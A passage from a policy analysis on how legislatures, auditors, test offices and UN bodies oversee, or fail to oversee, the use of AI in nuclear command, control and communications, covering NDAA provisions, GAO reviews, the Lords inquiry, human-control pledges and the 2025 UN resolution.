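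Other nuclear requests now concern AI directly. One in July 2026 was for an AI tool to help maintain the Minuteman III, the current American land-based missile, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has also issued an AI request. A maintenance tool, like a model that predicts how warheads age, would not interpret signs of an attack, so its success would be weak evidence that AI is safe to use in early warning.

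### Public comment and environmental review

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish proposed regulations, accept public comments and respond to the important ones. A court can overturn a regulation if the agency ignored a serious objection. People who answer a military request for information have no comparable protection, and the military never has to explain what it did with their ideas.

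The Act exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function". Even without that exemption, most decisions about NC3 would fall outside the comment process, because a sensor's alarm threshold or the specification for a decision-support program is not a regulation that tells the public what to do. The Act also exempts contracts, although a separate law requires comment on important general purchasing rules. The Pentagon took comments in this way on its cybersecurity standards for contractors, so the public could comment on how a company must protect military information but not on whether that company's model should interpret radar data.

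Environmental law gives the public another way to learn about and comment on some nuclear weapons projects. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major projects that could significantly harm the environment, and normally to involve the public. The Air Force did this for the Sentinel missile, which is to replace the Minuteman III. Its study, completed in 2023, covered construction at bases and launch sites, and matters such as land, water, traffic and housing for workers. Residents could comment on these. The study showed where some of the new infrastructure would go, but it did not test the software that would carry a launch order.

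The Supreme Court considered the conflict between environmental review and nuclear secrecy in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). The Navy had built ammunition stores in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, but for security reasons it would neither confirm nor deny plans to keep any there. It had concluded that the project did not need a full environmental impact statement. Local groups sued because the Navy had not considered the risk of a nuclear accident. An appeals court ordered the Navy to write an impact statement about the hypothetical storage of nuclear weapons, which would not disclose whether any were present.

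The Supreme Court reversed that order. It held that the environmental law was meant both to make officials consider environmental effects and to inform the public, but that the duty to inform the public was subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, including the one for classified material. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at the site, it might have to prepare an impact statement for its own use and keep it secret. Because of that secrecy, a court could not establish whether the Navy had made such a proposal or decide whether it had broken the law, so outsiders could not enforce the duty to study the risk.

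A later case concerned part of NC3 itself, the Ground Wave Emergency Network. The Air Force was building these radio towers in the 1980s to carry messages after a nuclear explosion had disrupted other communications. Opponents in Oregon argued that the network's environmental assessments should have covered the effects of nuclear war. In *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), a federal appeals court held that the connection between building the towers and a nuclear war was too remote to require this. An AI program for a warning centre would be even harder to challenge on these grounds, since installing it might involve no construction.

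## Congress, its auditors and the Pentagon's test office

Members of Congress can learn about NC3 in ways that courts and public notices do not offer ordinary citizens. They can write reporting duties into law, withhold money until officials comply, question commanders in closed session and have GAO, their auditor, investigate. They do much of this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Section 1638 of the act for 2025 deals directly with AI and nuclear weapons but uses none of these powers.

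### Section 1638 and positive human action

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. The first part gives Congress's opinion. Congress sees opportunities for AI to make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, speed up planning and improve the modelling of warheads, and it asks for "particular care" that AI does not make these systems easier to compromise. The second part states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". This covers the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

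Congress did not define that last term. In its ordinary sense, a positive action is something a person has to do before a process can continue, such as turning a key. Requiring one is stricter than allowing a veto. If software launched a missile unless an officer stopped it within a minute, a person would nominally be in control, but the launch would not require a positive action.

The principle covers only the execution of a decision. Suppose a model misreads sensor data, the president believes the resulting warning and orders a strike, and crews carry out the order by hand. The principle would be satisfied because people took all the required actions. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised more broadly to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, as the Congressional Research Service notes.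 Early warning is not among the three ways Congress listed in section 1638, though a lawyer could argue that it is a nuclear safeguard under that section. The statute's one advantage over the posture review is that it remains law until Congress changes it, whereas a new administration can drop its predecessor's policy.

The opinion in the first part has no legal force. The policy in the second part gives officials a standard, but Congress wrote "should" rather than "shall", named no responsible official, set no test, deadline or penalty, and required no report or briefing. Committee members can still raise the policy at a hearing, and a commander who ignored it would have to explain why. The public can read the standard but cannot find out whether a particular system meets it.

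Descriptions of section 1638 tend to make it sound stronger than it is. AGORA's summary says that it "requires" AI not to compromise nuclear safeguards. The campaign group Encode, which says it helped develop the provision, announced in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the measure keeps final authorisation firmly under human control. Its supporters intended this, but the text contains no means of ensuring it.

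Congress can back its demands for information with funding limits and GAO reviews. In the defense authorization act for 2026, it withheld part of the defense secretary's funding until the department handed over copies of military orders and unedited video of certain strikes, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that Congress also ordered the Air Force to report every year on the cost and progress of the B-21 bomber, and the head of GAO to judge whether the report was adequate. A similar rule for AI might require Strategic Command to list every AI function in NC3, with its error rates and the results of trials with operators, which GAO could then check. Even if the details stayed secret, the public could learn how many systems were on the list and whether GAO found the testing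 adequate.

### The 2026 act and the 2027 bill

President Trump signed the 2026 act on 18 December 2025. Neither the Federation of American Scientists' summary nor Liang's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (2026) lists a new rule on AI in NC3 among the act's nuclear provisions. The law is very long, so both summaries could have omitted a minor provision. The act has a subtitle on AI, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places among the cyberspace provisions.

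The most relevant nuclear change affects the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials that one proposal would expand to include DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office. The council used to review only the National Nuclear Security Administration's plans and budget. According to Liang, it may now also review those of the military departments each year. These departments buy most NC3 equipment, so the council could question an AI component before the money is spent. But the council's members are government officials, and the change doesn't let outsiders see any more of their work.

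Congress had still not finished the 2027 act in the autumn of 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. A motion to begin considering the Senate's bill failed on 14 July because it won by only 50 votes to 46 and ending debate takes 60, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). When members returned after the November elections, they still had to negotiate and pass a joint version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats were about to take control of both chambers and had promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, so any provision left out of that version could return in a different form.

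The Senate bill may contain a firmer rule on nuclear AI than section 1638, which uses the word "should". PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an unofficial summary from a bill-tracking service, lists rules on testing, verification and human oversight that would apply before the military develops or fields AI in weapons. It also says the bill would ban some uses outright, including using AI "to decide a nuclear launch". The ban's effect would depend on the bill's exact wording, so it can't be judged from a summary. A rule against letting AI decide would still allow a model to classify a radar track or rank the president's options, which are the uses military planners discuss.

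The House committee's bill would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development through operation. If the programme included classified systems, it could produce the kind of failure records that NORAD did not keep before June 1980. MeriTalk does not mention any public reporting. The bill would also set up a framework to speed up the security approval and deployment of AI models, so officials might be recording failures while under pressure to approve systems faster.

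Another House provision would reduce what Congress learns. Officials now report every two years on their plans for nuclear weapons, delivery systems and command and control. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the subcommittee on strategic forces proposed a report every four years instead. The amendment would also shorten the period that some of the report covers, from ten years to that of the Pentagon's regular spending plan. In one passage it would replace plans to "enhance the safety, security, and reliability of" with plans to "sustain and modernize", so that passage would no longer require officials to write about safety, though they still could.

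The subcommittee did ask for new information about one aspect of NC3, the use of commercial satellite services. The defense secretary would have to brief the House committee on this by March 2027, including on the benefits of several communication paths for NC3 aircraft. General Hyten and the satellite company ViaSat had promoted this idea in 2019. The request concerns how to buy such services, not whether an outsider has checked that they would survive an attack.

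The Senate bill takes a tougher approach to a command aircraft than to the policy on AI, which carries no financial penalty. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a section that would limit funds until the Pentagon reports how it will acquire an "Airborne Command Post capability". *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes limits on officials' travel as another form of pressure in the bill. The future of the command post mission is uncertain because the E-130J, the planned replacement for the E-6B, will only relay orders to submarines. General Cotton told Congress in 2025 that a study would help decide what takes over the launching of land-based missiles.

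### The oversight council and the yearly cyber assessment

Congress has imposed some permanent duties that produce information about NC3. In 2013, in section 171a of title 10 of the U.S. Code, it created a council to oversee the command and communications systems that national leaders rely on, because some lawmakers doubted that the Pentagon could set priorities among so many programmes. The council consists of senior defence officials and commanders, so it is not an outside assessor, but it can see across the military services that own the individual systems.

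The council has a part in the yearly assessment of whether nuclear command and control could work through a cyberattack. U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets out the procedure in section 499:

1. The commanders of Strategic Command and Cyber Command jointly assess the system against attacks by Russia, China and any other threat they identify, and recommend remedies.
2. They report to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for submission to the council. The report must describe their method and its technical basis, and state how confident each commander is that the nuclear deterrent could carry out its mission against a top-level cyber threat.
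3. The council passes the report to the secretary of defense with any comments.
4. The secretary has 90 days from the submission of the commanders' report to send it to the defence committees of Congress, with the comments of the council and the secretary.

Requiring each commander to state a separate level of confidence is sensible, because a joint rating might hide disagreement. If the head of Cyber Command trusts the system less than the head of Strategic Command does, legislators can ask why. But Strategic Command operates much of what it assesses, and its commander also sits on the council that comments on the result. Congress therefore gets a detailed self-assessment and has to arrange any independent check separately.

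Section 499 covers cyberattacks. It would probably cover an enemy corrupting a model's training data, but it would not cover a model misclassifying an unfamiliar natural event as a launch, or an officer trusting a wrong recommendation. The commanders could discuss such failures in their report, but the law does not require them to.

The same section requires the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to brief the armed services committees every quarter on breaches of "critical intelligence parameters". These are the limits that a weapon's designers assumed on what an enemy can do. If an enemy exceeds one, for example with a new kind of jammer, the weapon may no longer work as intended. In equivalent briefings on AI, officials would tell legislators when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. Under a 2021 amendment, all of section 499 expires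 on 31 December 2027.

Outsiders have seen only indirect evidence of the first assessment. In December 2020, Breaking Defense noticed a provision in the defence bill ordering the secretary to produce a plan, with a schedule and resources, for acting on the assessment's findings and recommendations. The provision also required new arrangements for defending the system and overseeing the work. The publication's sources, including spokespeople for the Senate committee and Strategic Command, would not comment. Breaking Defense concluded that the assessment had alarmed Congress. That inference is reasonable, because legislators rarely demand a comprehensive repair plan for a system they think is sound. But they may have been reacting to one grave weakness, many small ones, or slow progress on problems they already knew about.

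Congress later added to these duties, telling the Pentagon in the 2024 act to develop a "threat-driven cyber defense construct" for NC3. The same act grouped NC3 spending into one budget category and required a yearly assessment of whether the funding was adequate, according to the Congressional Research Service. The grouping makes it easier to see the government's total spending on NC3, but a fully funded system may still give false warnings.

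### What the auditors can publish

GAO's recent published work on NC3 is strongest on cost and schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO has recommended that the Pentagon give Congress more information about both, and its June 2024 assessment of major weapon programmes pointed to possible delays and cost increases in some NC3 systems. Delays also matter for safety, because a late replacement keeps old equipment in service and may leave less time for tests. But GAO's recent findings do not include the rate of false alarms or missed attacks. GAO did explain publicly how the warning system had failed in its 1981 audit of NORAD, partly because newspapers had already reported the failures.

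GAO's 2018 report on the cybersecurity of weapon systems is a better example of how it publishes secret findings. The auditors reviewed Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that testers had routinely discovered serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. In one case, a two-person team gained access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. According to another test report, only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment had been corrected. Some programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed test results as unrealistic.

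GAO did not name the systems with these weaknesses, in order to protect the weapons. Readers can see a pattern across the department, including officials' overconfidence, but cannot tell whether any of the weaknesses were in NC3. This is probably a reasonable tradeoff for a report on cybersecurity. GAO could report on AI similarly, for example by stating how many nuclear-related models had undergone realistic tests, without naming the models or describing how they failed.

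When GAO cannot publish a report at all, its title, number and date may still appear on the agency's list of restricted reports, which is enough for a journalist or a member of Congress to ask about it. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GAO, which has its own rules for requests. The department that classified the information still controls its release.

The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates from inside the department and also reports to Congress, sometimes reveals less about an evaluation than its title would suggest. In July 2021 the office announced an evaluation of the "football", the case of war plans that follows the president. A second case had been with Vice President Mike Pence in the Capitol on 6 January, when rioters came close to him. The evaluators wanted to know whether officials would find out promptly if a case were lost, stolen or compromised, and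 whether they had adequate procedures to respond. The announcement made a useful question public, but the inspector general has a strong reason to keep a detailed answer secret, because a thief could learn from it how long a missing case would go unnoticed.

### The test office and its cuts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees weapons tests, while auditors mostly review what others have tested. Congress created the office in 1983 because many members did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. Operational tests use ordinary crews under realistic conditions, unlike laboratory trials, which engineers run to see whether a component meets its specification. For major programmes, the director approves the test plans and reports to the defence secretary and Congress before full production begins. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent,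 and the office does not report to the services or to the officials who buy weapons.

The Pentagon's test office publishes an annual report, one of the few regular sources of independent test findings on American weapons. Its most direct public remark on NC3 as a whole is a short passage in its 2019 report on cyber resilience, which Breaking Defense quotes. The passage mentions a special classified review of NC3 that Strategic Command, the Pentagon's chief information officer and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had requested. The review was to describe the state of the system and identify ways to make it more dependable and secure. Officials presented the results to "the highest levels of DOD leadership", and the office credited them with "a significant increase in focus". Readers can conclude that the review found something leaders thought important, but not what it was or whether anyone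 has fixed it.

The office has published more on how to test AI. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual, written by the test office, on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers need separate guidance because a learning system may perform well on data similar to its training data and badly on anything else, and because its behaviour can change when developers retrain it. Outsiders can use the manual to judge whether the department's approach is sensible, but to judge an NC3 model they would need the results of testing that model according to the manual.

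On 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. The office had employed 94 people besides the contractors, so it lost about half its staff. Hegseth's memorandum cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. It argued that the services and combatant commands already did much of the testing, and that less duplication would get weapons to the forces faster.

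Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. He warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes, leaving troops with weapons that nobody had tested properly. The services run most of the tests, so the Pentagon's argument about duplication has some merit, but the office exists to check whether those tests are realistic and whether the services describe the results fairly.

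The public cannot tell how the cuts affected NC3, because the relevant tests were already secret. If a smaller test office misses a fault in an ordinary weapon, journalists, soldiers or foreign customers may eventually notice it. Nobody outside government operates a missile-warning centre, so the loss of an internal checker is harder to compensate for there. The law requires the director's report before full production, but an AI model might be added to an existing warning system as a software update, with no new production decision to trigger a report. The system's users would then depend on the office's remaining staff to notice the update and insist on a test.

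The 2027 bills would change testing again. The House Armed Services Committee says its cyber and technology proposals would let the official in charge of test facilities establish regional hubs and would have the department try near-real-time cyber monitoring in command-and-control systems. According to PRIA's summary, the Senate bill would make the commander of a proposed organisation for robotic and autonomous systems the main operational tester of such systems. That commander would know the systems well but would also have an interest in their success.

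### AI inventories and the 2024 framework

A public list of where the government uses AI would be a simpler form of oversight. Federal agencies have published such inventories since President Trump's executive order of December 2020 required them, and citizens can learn from them, for instance, that an agency has a model for sorting benefit claims. But the order exempted AI in defence and national security systems. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on federal AI, which sets current rules for civilian agencies, also excludes AI that forms part of a national security system.

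The legal definition of a national security system includes any system that involves the command and control of military forces or is an integral part of a weapon. This definition fully covers NC3, so the absence of a nuclear warning model from the public inventories does not indicate whether one exists.

GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon's list of its own AI projects was incomplete, partly because the first version covered only unclassified projects and only some kinds of funding. GAO recommended a plan with milestones for completing it. Including classified systems would help cleared overseers even if the public never saw the list, since nobody can audit a model without knowing that the military uses it.

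In October 2024, the Biden White House issued a framework for AI in national security that filled part of this gap. It barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons, repeating the posture review's broader promise. Agencies also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses of AI, including any waivers of the rules. The inventory would have given one office outside the Pentagon, but not the public, an overview of these uses.

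It is unclear whether officials still apply the framework. It accompanied a presidential memorandum that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. Neither of Trump's orders names the framework, so they did not cancel it outright. Section 1638 still applies, but it is narrower and does not fully replace the framework's ban on removing people from the steps that inform a decision.

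The administration has also signalled that it wants to revise its rules on autonomous weapons. At an open Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Joni Ernst, the subcommittee's chair, asked whether the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, last updated in 2023, was keeping pace with the weapons it governs. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited new threats and lessons from the war with Iran, and expected such policies to change more often. Frequent changes make it harder for legislators to know which rules applied when the military tested and approved a particular system, though they may suit a fast-moving technology.

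## Open calls for evidence by the House of Lords and the United Nations

Congress can withhold money or send auditors to learn about a secret system. In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, instead invited anyone with relevant knowledge to submit evidence on AI in weapons. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General collected views on military AI from governments and other organisations. Neither call was specifically about nuclear weapons, but public arguments about AI in nuclear command, control and communications followed both.

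### The Lords inquiry

The Lords set up the Committee on AI in Weapon Systems in January 2023 under Lord Lisvane, a former chief clerk of the House of Commons. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones and submitted written evidence itself. The Ministry of Defence gave oral and written evidence and also briefed the committee in private.

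The campaigners complained that the committee's members came entirely from the political and military establishment, and Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called the committee's report "hardly radical". That background makes the committee's criticism of the ministry more telling, because its members were not habitual opponents of military technology. The ministry had said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach to AI, but the committee's December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, said "we have not found this yet to be the case".

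The committee could not find out how much the Ministry of Defence spent on AI, and asked it to publish a yearly figure. The ministry replied in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that this would be "extremely challenging" because AI is usually one component of a larger programme. It compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone. The difficulty is real, but it also suggests that the ministry may not have had a complete list of its AI components, which any assessor would need before deciding what to examine. GAO had found in 2022 that the Pentagon's list was incomplete.

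Another gap concerned the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the ministry had set up in 2021. The panel was chaired by one of the ministry's most senior officials and had members from the armed forces, universities, industry and civil society. By the time of the reply, it had met six times. The committee wanted the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with a yearly report. The ministry conceded that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the minutes, terms and membership shortly. It was also considering how far an independent group of experts could examine sensitive military uses of AI. Such a group might have become an outside assessor with access to secrets, but the ministry did not say whether it would have any role in nuclear systems.

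### The proposed ban on AI in nuclear command

The committee also recommended that the government "lead international efforts to achieve a prohibition" on AI in NC3. This was one of more than thirty numbered conclusions and recommendations, most of which concerned autonomous weapons. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, an official summary, gives some of the reasons. An enemy could hack an AI tool or tamper with its training data, and users could mistake its statistical correlations for facts. These risks apply to machine-learning systems in general, so the committee could cite them without knowing anything about British warning or launch procedures. Parnas had argued against missile-defence software in much the same way.

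A ban would be hard to define because nuclear command systems already use rule-based software, and the recommendation does not specify which programs would count as AI. It would also leave out some of the systems that could matter most in a crisis. Lisvane acknowledged in an interview with Salerno-Garthwaite (2023), published in *Lords MoD need complete reset for AI and autonomous weapons*, that intelligence gathered with AI could influence political and military decisions at times of tension. Shanahan later raised the same concern about American systems outside NC3.

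The ministry answered in a single paragraph. It said the government had committed to keeping human political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and was encouraging other nuclear states to do the same. It also promised to keep taking part in international talks on AI and strategic risk. It neither accepted nor openly rejected a prohibition. The committee had asked which technology should be allowed into the system, but the ministry's commitment concerned who would control the weapons. The commitment permits any amount of AI in NC3 and does not reveal whether any is used.

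Because the committee had asked for an international ban, the government could reply by describing its diplomacy and say nothing about its own equipment. If the committee had asked Britain to exclude machine learning from its own NC3, the government would have found it harder to answer without saying something about that system, though the ministry could still have refused on grounds of secrecy.

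When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). But the government had declined several of the measures behind that advice. For example, it had refused to adopt the committee's definitions of autonomous weapons because it feared campaigners would use them as the basis for a treaty banning some systems.

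In February 2025, the government was asked more directly who was working on integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and whether it had commissioned research on high-risk uses. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, replied that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and that by long-standing policy the government does not discuss nuclear command and control in detail (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). The prime minister's authority is important for human control, but it leaves open how software might shape the warning or advice that a prime minister receives.

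### Secret scrutiny by Parliament

The Lords committee had expected secrecy to be an obstacle. It accepted that some policy was highly sensitive, but said there were established ways to handle such information and that ministers must not use secrecy to "sidestep accountability". Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* notes that many of the committee's recommendations were about improving oversight and building democratic support.

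In reply, the ministry promised to share "suitable information" about classified programmes with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms", without naming one. It cited its private briefings to the inquiry as evidence of its openness. Such briefings can help members ask better questions, but members cannot use the contents to support a public finding. Officials also choose what to present, whereas an auditor such as GAO can choose the files itself. The Lords committee was temporary, and the House of Lords lists no current inquiries for it, so it could not check in later years whether the ministry had kept its promises.

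Britain has a stronger arrangement for overseeing intelligence. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose present powers come from a 2013 law, is made up of members of both houses of Parliament who may read secret material. It oversees MI5, MI6, the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and some other intelligence work, including in parts of the Ministry of Defence. Before the committee publishes a report, the prime minister can remove material that would harm the agencies' work. Ministers can also withhold some information from the committee. Its remit is intelligence and security, so it is not a general auditor of nuclear weapons or the systems that command them.

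A similar committee for secret defence programmes would let elected politicians examine AI in NC3 without publishing its weaknesses. It would need technical staff who could understand a test report and a legal right to see documents. It could start with the work of the internal group that appears to audit weaknesses in the British deterrent. Berghofer found little public information about that group. The ministry did not propose such a committee in its response to the Lords' recommendation on secrecy, and its promise of "appropriate mechanisms" gives Parliament no new right to information.

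### The pledges of human control

The British reply relied on a pledge of human control. Other nuclear-armed states have made similar pledges, but the wording varies in ways that matter for AI. The United States, Britain and France made a joint pledge in a 2022 statement for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a narrower principle. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, quotes both but attributes the earlier wording only to France and Britain.

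| Pledge | Key words | What the words cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Critical steps before and after the decision |
| United States and China, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision itself |
| Britain, in its 2024 reply to the Lords | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | The weapons in general, with no particular step named |

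Like section 1638, the American and Chinese pledge would allow a model to send leaders a missile warning that nobody had checked, because a person would still make the decision. The 2022 pledge would probably forbid this, since classifying a signal as a launch informs the decision and seems critical. But that pledge does not define "critical", so each government can judge which actions count. The British phrase is even vaguer. A prime minister could have political control of the weapons while relying entirely on a machine for information about an attack.

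The American and Chinese pledge is still significant because the two rivals committed to the same wording, and China had not joined the 2022 statement. The pledge's narrow scope may have made agreement easier, since Xi and Biden did not have to settle how their warning centres should work or reveal anything about them.

None of the three pledges sets a standard for how well a person must exercise control. An officer who catches 99% of a model's false attack warnings lets through one in a hundred on average, while an officer who catches half lets through fifty times as many, even though a human is present in both cases. The share caught depends on training, time, the design of the display and how much the officer trusts the model, and none of the pledges mentions these.

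The pledges also provide no means of checking compliance, such as inspections, exchange of test results or a duty to report changes. A government could remove a person from one step in a warning centre without any change visible to satellites or foreign diplomats. Whether anyone could verify such a pledge without exposing the system is a separate technical problem. For now, outsiders can compare a government's statements over time and ask about changes in wording, but they have to trust that its practice matches those statements.

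### The Secretary-General's consultation

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the opportunities and challenges that military AI presents for international peace and security. It focused on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which diplomats were already discussing separately. The call was open to all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The Secretary-General was to summarise states' views in a report and attach the submissions.

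The UN General Assembly's invitation was wider than the Lords' call, and it included nuclear-armed governments, which know far more about their own NC3 systems than most academics and campaigners do. But the Assembly had asked for views on a broad subject, not for facts about any system. A government could write about logistics, international law or the benefits of AI without mentioning nuclear command, and nobody would cross-examine it as the Lords had cross-examined the Ministry of Defence.

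A year later the Assembly decided, in resolution 80/58, to hold informal meetings in Geneva on the Secretary-General's report. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, states were to discuss his observations and conclusions, proposals for new norms, and next steps. The office would then write a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. States and non-governmental organisations met for three days in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. Outsiders could take part, but the mandate did not require any state to describe its systems.

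The United States and Russia opposed even this process. The American delegation claimed that the resolution risked creating a regime of global governance with centralised control over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That is a large claim about a resolution whose main practical result was a three-day meeting and a written summary, but the delegation was presumably objecting to where such talks might lead, since non-binding discussions sometimes come before treaties.

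### The 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command

In October 2025 Mexico proposed a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted the draft with it, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Arms Control Association calls the resolution the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in these systems. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

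The preamble warns that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide, shorten the time they have to respond, and produce misleading outputs or hallucinations. In the main text, the Assembly made these requests:

- It demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI.
- It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this control and putting it into practice, and stating that NC3 systems using AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons.
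- It asked those states to inform relevant international forums voluntarily about these measures and how they carry them out, "without prejudice to national security".
- It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

The demand is broader than the American and Chinese pledge because it applies to all of NC3, not only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vague, because the Assembly did not define control or oversight. The third of the four requests, that governments explain how they implement human control, would help an outside assessor most. Such an explanation could show, for example, at which steps a person has to approve a model's output. But the request is voluntary, and each government would decide for itself what the exception for national security covers.

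The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly then voted 118 to 9 in favour, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, six nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and China, abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, summarises the reasons given by six of the nine nuclear-armed states.

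| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond NC3, and differences in how states manage NC3 and what they disclose |

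The three Western states described the text correctly. The preamble mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as better verification, and not for warning or communications. But the resolution would not stop a state from seeking benefits in NC3. The Assembly demanded human control over systems that use AI, which implies that some systems may use it. Adding a sentence about benefits would have met the objection without changing what the resolution asked anyone to do.

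The resolution that France and Britain voted against included a demand close to their own promise to keep humans in control of critical steps. Unlike their promise, it also asked for policies to be published and for an explanation of how they work in practice. It is unclear from their votes whether this request was their real objection, because they voted on the whole text and gave a different reason for opposing it.

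Russia's argument has some practical basis, because only the nuclear-armed states know enough about their own systems to negotiate detailed safeguards. But accepting it would also let those states decide when everyone else may raise the subject, even though a mistaken launch could kill people in countries that have no such weapons. Pakistan's point about disclosure is harder to dismiss. A state with a small arsenal may fear that publishing its procedures would reveal more about its deterrent than the same disclosure would reveal about that of the United States, which already publishes a great deal. A common reporting format would have to allow for this, for instance by covering which steps require human approval but not where or how that approval takes place.

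The resolution is not legally binding, but RSIS thinks it matters because it creates expectations about responsible conduct and a place to continue the discussion. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research organisation ORF, gives more weight to rivalry between the major powers, their uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. ORF's caution seems justified, at least for now, because the states that voted in favour have no nuclear command systems, and the states that have them have not accepted even a voluntary request to explain them.

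### The treaty conferences of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered another forum, one that includes the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and most of the world's non-nuclear states. Its parties hold a review conference about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports. It therefore produced no final document that could have turned the separate pledges of human control into a shared commitment, and governments' statements there about AI remain national positions.

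In December 2026 the 75 countries that are parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons adopted a declaration warning that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early warning could raise the risks of nuclear weapons. It called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Agreement was easier because no government present would have to change its own command system. The declaration adds political pressure but contains no information about how any warning centre works.

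### What respondents can contribute

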